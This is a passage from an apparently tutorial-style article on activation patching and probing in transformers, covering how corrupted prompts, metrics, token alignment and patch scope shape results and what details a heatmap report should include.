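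Another way to test a probe is to remove the direction it uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) did this in small models trained on bracket sequences. Probes could read each bracket's nesting depth, but removing the depth directions had little effect on the models' predictions. Patching the closing bracket recovered essentially nothing before attention in layer 1 and everything after it.

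Such a test needs a strong enough edit. When Khan and colleagues removed their probe's direction from Laya's markers, the scores changed less than when they removed a random direction. They drew no conclusion about whether the model used the probe's direction.

### When a patch succeeds and a probe fails

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the opposite pattern in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects. They ran it on an image with two objects and on the same image with the second object removed, then copied the state of the remaining object from the two-object run into the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the count from 1 to 2, although probes there could read the total only poorly.

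In the last layers, probes read the total from the objects with over 90% accuracy, but patching the objects no longer changed the answer. The model produces its answer at a separate summary token. Probes read the count there from the middle layers onwards, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the summary token was still taking in information from the objects, which would be the same problem as with Laya's markers.

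A patch can work where a probe fails because the state holds only part of the information the model needs, or holds it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. Results on images with more objects favour the first explanation. Patches on these images often raised the count without reaching the right total, which suggests that each object's state contained only rough information about it.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found a similar mismatch in how language models represent the sizes of numbers. The late layers represented sizes in a well-organised way but had no effect on comparisons, whereas layer 5 was less organised but had a small effect of 2.8 percentage points.

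### Frame order in video models

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) used both methods to study how models represent the order of video frames. Shuffling the frames made Qwen3-VL-4B worse at answering questions about short clips. Rahman then replaced the video tokens' states at different layers with their states from the unshuffled run.

| Run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original video | 70.3% |
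| Shuffled frames | 56.8% |
| Shuffled, patched at layer 0 | 68.7% |
| Shuffled, patched at layers 0–2 | 70.6% |
| Shuffled, patched at layers 18–35 | 65.5% |

The model adds more image features in its first three layers, so patching layer 0 alone does not fully restore accuracy. In the two model families that don't do this, the layer 0 patch restored accuracy completely because it restored every changed input. The late patch restores less, probably because information from the shuffled frames has already reached the text tokens by then.

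A probe gave a very different result for the early layers. It predicted each frame's place in the sequence, which guessing would get right about 10% of the time. Its accuracy was 16% at the input, 27% just before layer 3 and 84% by layer 20. The model receives the frames in the right order, but their states at the input contain little that directly identifies each one's place, and the middle layers build a representation of it.

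To do so, they rely on position numbers, which every attention layer uses when it compares tokens. Rahman reversed these numbers but kept the frames in their normal order, and accuracy fell to 65.5%. Patching in the clean states of the video tokens just before layer 3 left accuracy at 65.5%.

| Probe accuracy just before layer | 3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 27% | 35% | 47% | 84% |
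| Reversed position numbers | 22% | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Reversed, with clean states before layer 3 | 27% | 25% | 16% | 18% |

The patched run starts with as much signal as the normal run but loses it within about five layers. The residual stream does not store the position numbers, so the patch could not correct them, and every layer from 3 onwards still used the reversed numbers. The patch failed even though it supplied the same states from which the normal run builds the frame order.

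## How prompts, metrics and token alignment change the heatmap

Two experimenters can run the same sweep on the same model and get different heatmaps, because their choices of corrupted prompt, scoring metric and rule for matching tokens all affect which cells are bright.

### What each corrupted prompt traces

Patching can only reveal information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a prompt that begins "John and Mary went to the store" and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Changing the three names in different ways lets patching trace different properties.

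| Names in the corrupted prompt | What the change traces |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Which names appear |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer's name and its place in the first clause |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer's name, but not its place |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name is repeated at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Everything relevant to the task |

In the second row, the correct answer changes from Mary, the second name, to John, the first. In the third row, it also changes to John, but John is now the second name. The answer's position stays the same, so patching cannot reveal how the model tracks that position.

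Nanda suggests isolating the effect of name position by swapping the first two names to give "Mary and John … John". The answer is still Mary, but her name now comes first. Recovery is of little use here because the two prompts have the same answer and nearly the same logit difference. A patch could still have a visible effect. If the last token's state marks the first name as the one to ignore, copying it into the reordered prompt should make the model answer "John", which is wrong for both prompts.

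In factual recall, the change made to the prompt determines what patching traces. Heimersheim and Nanda note that replacing "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation traces the language of the prompt, while replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces whether the answer should be a city or a country.

Zhang and Nanda found that which attention heads stand out in GPT-2 small depends largely on which words in the prompt are changed. When they changed the repeated name, patching individual heads revealed only one of the three main name movers. When they instead replaced the two names in the first clause, all three appeared in nearly every version of the experiment, but the S-inhibition heads no longer did. Both groups belong to the circuit, so an experimenter who tried only one of these changes would miss part of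 it.

A substitute must also match the original word in every other respect. The researchers who traced the docstring circuit once replaced "param" with "arg", not realising that the model treats "param" specially. Head 0.2 attends differently when certain words appear, so the swap changed more than they intended. The model also treats "self" very differently from ordinary argument names.

### Random noise and swapped words

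Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, so there is no need to find a substitute. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of equally long prompts, such as "Chromebook Pixel is developed by" and "Wii MotionPlus is developed by". The subject was corrupted either by adding noise to its token embeddings or by swapping in the subject from the paired prompt. The clean outputs of five adjacent MLPs at a time were then restored at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but had no clear peak there with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

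Swapping tokens sometimes gives a sharper result than adding noise. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers produced peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, while for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same result.

The name task in GPT-2 small may help explain why adding noise and swapping names give different results. On ordinary prompts, the name mover heads direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the repeated name preserves this pattern but exchanges the roles of the two names. Adding noise to the repeated name makes the heads split their attention almost evenly, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the signal from the S-inhibition heads then gives a recovery of only 0.49, compared with 1.04 after a swap.

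Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training and disrupts the mechanism under study. They call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. Competition between answers may also contribute, because a swapped prompt supports a specific rival answer, which a patch has to outweigh as well as restoring the right one.

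These experiments patched MLPs and attention heads, so the size of the difference may not carry over to a residual stream heatmap. The same concern still applies, because a residual stream sweep that uses noise starts from the same disrupted run.

The amount of noise also affects the heatmap. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right answer, which leaves little for a patch to restore. Noise has the advantage of never changing a prompt's length, but Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps where possible, with noise as an alternative when no suitable substitute exists.

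### Probability, logit difference and rank

An invented example shows how the choice of metric changes the heatmap. The right answer is "Paris", the wrong one is "Rome", and all other tokens have negligible probability except in the last row. Patches A to D raise the logit difference in equal steps.

| Run | Logit difference | Recovery by logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | Recovery by probability | Rank of "Paris" |
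|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | −5 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 2 |
| Patch A | −3 | 0.2 | 4.7% | 0.04 | 2 |
| Patch B | −1 | 0.4 | 26.9% | 0.27 | 2 |
| Patch C | +1 | 0.6 | 73.1% | 0.73 | 1 |
| Patch D | +3 | 0.8 | 95.3% | 0.96 | 1 |
| Clean | +5 | 1 | 99.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Patch E (all 50,000 tokens equally likely) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.002% | −0.01 | Tied |

The step from the corrupted run to patch A and the step from patch B to patch C both add 2 to the logit difference, but the first raises the probability by 4 percentage points and the second by 46. A heatmap based on probability therefore has sharper edges than one based on logit difference. Rank is even coarser because it changes only between B and C, so patches A and B appear to have no effect.

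Patch E shows a weakness of the logit difference. The patch ruins the model's output, yet it recovers half of the gap because "Rome" no longer has the higher logit. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they recommend computing several metrics and checking whether the right answer's score rose or the wrong one's fell.

The metric can even change which token appears most important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every position in GPT-2 XL, again in windows of five layers. They then divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens.

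| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

If we corrupt the input with noise and measure the logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total effect than the subject's last token. Causal tracing also used noise but measured probability, so its emphasis on the subject's last token may partly reflect the metric.

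Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below 0. In the name task with a swapped name, the corrupted run gave the clean answer a probability of about 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than about 3 percentage points. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the 2.7 that Zhang and Nanda required to count a head as important. The head did show up when they measured logit difference, which has no lower bound.

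### Recoveries below 0 and above 1, and averages

As in the Einstein and Swift example, a patch can push the score below the corrupted baseline or above the clean one. With component patches, the score can exceed the clean baseline when the experimenter restores heads that support the right answer but not those that oppose it.

A residual stream patch can also overshoot. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, a model chooses between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. The clean prompt includes an eight-month deadline, which makes the model choose the earlier payment, and the corrupted prompt has no deadline. Patching the stream at one token near the choice gave a recovery of about 1.4 at layers 24 and 25, so the patched run favored the earlier payment more strongly than the clean run. The patched state was the same as in the clean run,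 so the extra effect must come from how later layers combined it with the rest of the corrupted prompt.

Recovery can also be extreme because the two baselines are close together. In this invented example, the second pair of prompts barely differs.

| | Corrupted | Clean | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pair 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Average logit differences | −1.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

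Averaging the two recoveries gives 1.75, while averaging the logit differences before computing recovery gives 0.56. The first method can let a prompt pair dominate the heatmap even when its clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference.

Averages can also hide effects with opposite signs. If a patch gives a recovery of 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, its cell shows 0. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, avoids this by averaging the absolute changes in the logit. But then a patch that helps the model looks the same as one that harms it.

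The heatmap also depends on which prompts are included. For a task in which the model classifies goals as short-term or long-term, *Temporal Preference Concepts* kept only the 160 of 200 prompt pairs that the model answered correctly, so the results do not cover prompts on which it fails. The study resampled the remaining pairs 10,000 times to calculate 95% confidence intervals.

### Prompts of different lengths

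An extra token in one prompt of a pair misaligns every later column of the grid. Averaging over pairs can also misalign columns, because the subject might be the third token in one pair and the fifth to seventh in another.

Most researchers keep token positions aligned by using substitutes with the same number of tokens. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, enforces this automatically because its methods subtract one run's activations from the other's at each position. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* patches only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, since deleting words or adding distracting ones changes the number of tokens. It also excludes any remaining pairs of unequal length. Excluding these prompts preserves the layer-by-token grid, but the results may not apply to them.

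Padding makes more prompt pairs usable. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) adds padding tokens within each section of the prompt until the lengths match. The padding can change the model's answer, so the study discards pairs whose logit difference after padding is above 5 or below -5.

Prompts of equal length can still have unrelated words at the same position. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) pairs "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" with "I just received an email about my PhD program today". Both have ten words, but "accepted" lines up with "an", and "dream" with "my". A bright cell at the fourth word then means that replacing the state for "an" with the state for "accepted" has a large effect.

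Grouping tokens by role makes it possible to average results over prompts whose tokens don't line up. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) labels stretches of text, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, averages its patching results over the positions before, at and after the target word. Grouping hides differences between tokens in the same group, and it still leaves open how to patch a two-token name in place of a one-token name.

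*Temporal Preference Concepts* handles unequal prompts by interpolating between section headings that both contain. If a section runs from $s_0$ to $s_1$ in the source prompt and from $t_0$ to $t_1$ in the target prompt, source position $p$ corresponds to target position

$$q = t_0 + (t_1 - t_0)\,\frac{p - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

Suppose a section covers positions 40 to 60 in the source and 40 to 50 in the target. Source position 50 then corresponds to target position 45, and source position 51 to 45.5. The experimenter has to round 45.5 to a whole token, so some source tokens must share a target token.

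The investment example shows a more serious limit. The clean prompt has 166 tokens and the corrupted prompt has 142, because it omits the 24 tokens that state the deadline. Those tokens have no counterparts in the corrupted prompt, so the procedure pairs them with tokens from a later section, where the model is asked to act.

Noising had its largest effect at these tokens, which the study takes as evidence that they hold the deadline. This is plausible, but the patch both removed the deadline and inserted states from an unrelated part of the other prompt. Comparing "8 months" with another deadline of the same token length would separate these effects, because every token would have a corresponding token in the other prompt.

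### How many positions one patch replaces

A description such as "we patched layer 10" does not specify whether the patch covered one position or all of them. This matters in Venkatesh's study of emotional tone, which examines where three small Llama and Qwen models process good and bad news. The clean prompt contains the news, and the corrupted prompt mentions the same topic neutrally. The score compares the log-probabilities of warm words such as "congratulations" with those of flat or negative ones such as "noted" and "sorry".

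Venkatesh replaced the residual stream with its clean state one layer at a time and recorded which layer had the largest effect. The effect peaked at 53% to 66% of the model's depth for good news and at 14% to 27% for bad news. Neither the description of the method nor an earlier account of the project, *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, specifies a token position.

Patching every position in prompts of equal length would give exactly the clean output at every layer, so the peak layer would depend only on rounding errors. Prompts padded to equal length could be an exception if the model ignores padding, because the patch does not change which positions the model ignores.

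The published results suggest that Venkatesh patched one position at a time. If the sweep had patched every position at once, the largest effect for each prompt would equal the full difference between its clean and corrupted scores, so the two would correlate perfectly. For good news, the correlation was only 0.11 to 0.37. The appendix also contains heatmaps with a separate value for each layer and position.

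The sign of the effect is also a problem, because bad news lowers the score and a patch that transfers it therefore has a negative effect. Venkatesh defines the top layer as the one with the maximum effect. If this means the highest value and not the largest change in either direction, the top layer for bad news is where the patch transfers the news least or moves the score the wrong way. Patches near the end of the prompt have little effect in the early layers because the news has not yet reached those positions. This alone could make bad news appear to peak early, so the contrast between good and bad news is not yet reliable evidence about where the models process them.

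In its layer sweep, *Temporal Preference Concepts* patches the last token before the model's choice and explains that patching all positions would be "uninformative".

Patching several adjacent layers together can also make a weak peak look strong. When Zhang and Nanda restored three, five or ten adjacent MLP outputs together, the peak effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring each output separately.

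### States that never occur together

A whole vector copied from another run is one the model produced while reading a real prompt, but its combination with the surrounding states may be unnatural. For example, after a patch, the last token might hold information about the Eiffel Tower while earlier tokens still hold information about the Colosseum. Later layers then process this mixture and may behave in ways they never would on ordinary text.

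The investment example offers some evidence of this. The study measured entropy, which shows how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. An even split between the two answers would give an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Under denoising, entropy was about 0.05 for patches before layer 20, peaked at about 1.4 around layers 22 and 23, and was 0.2 for patches after layer 24. The peak is about the entropy of four equally likely tokens, so the patched model was also giving probability to tokens other than the two answers. Under noising, entropy peaked at about 0.7, which an even split between the two answers could explain.

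Patching only part of a vector can produce an unnatural state. Suppose all natural states lie on the unit circle and include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that in simple settings like this one, enough patches of this kind will always produce such states. It also reports them in practice, including with a version of distributed alignment search, the method that isolated the starting day in the weekday experiments.

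Unnatural states are not always harmful, and researchers are still working out how to tell when they are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of ordinary ones:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how ordinary activations vary. By default, the library flags any activation with $D$ above 2, and labels it potentially harmful if the patch also has a sizeable effect on the output. But for normally distributed vectors of $n$ numbers, $D^2$ averages $n$, so a typical vector of 768 numbers would have a distance of about 28. Unless the measure is rescaled, a threshold of 2 would flag almost every activation. A large effect doesn't prove harm either, because patching an important state should also have a large effect.

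*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests such detectors on real models with added pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the experimenters know which interventions work through a pathway the model does not normally use. A detector for whole-vector patches would also need to examine later states, because the patched vector came from a real run and would probably pass the detector's check.

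Nanda's attribution patching, a linear approximation to activation patching, works poorly on whole residual vectors because the patches are large. Replacing a whole vector can change where heads attend, which neurons activate and how normalisation rescales the stream, so the score no longer changes linearly with the patch.

### What to report with a heatmap

A reader needs these details to interpret a heatmap or repeat the sweep:

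- every word that differs between the prompts, with the reason for choosing the substitutes
- the number of prompt pairs and the rule for excluding any
- the direction of the patch, and whether it comes before or after the layer
- the positions and layers that each patch replaces together
- the rule for matching tokens, and any tokens without a counterpart
- the metric, with the clean and corrupted scores before rescaling
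- the method of averaging, with confidence intervals and a few heatmaps for single prompts
- the cells whose values the transformer's structure fixes, as a check for mistakes in the code
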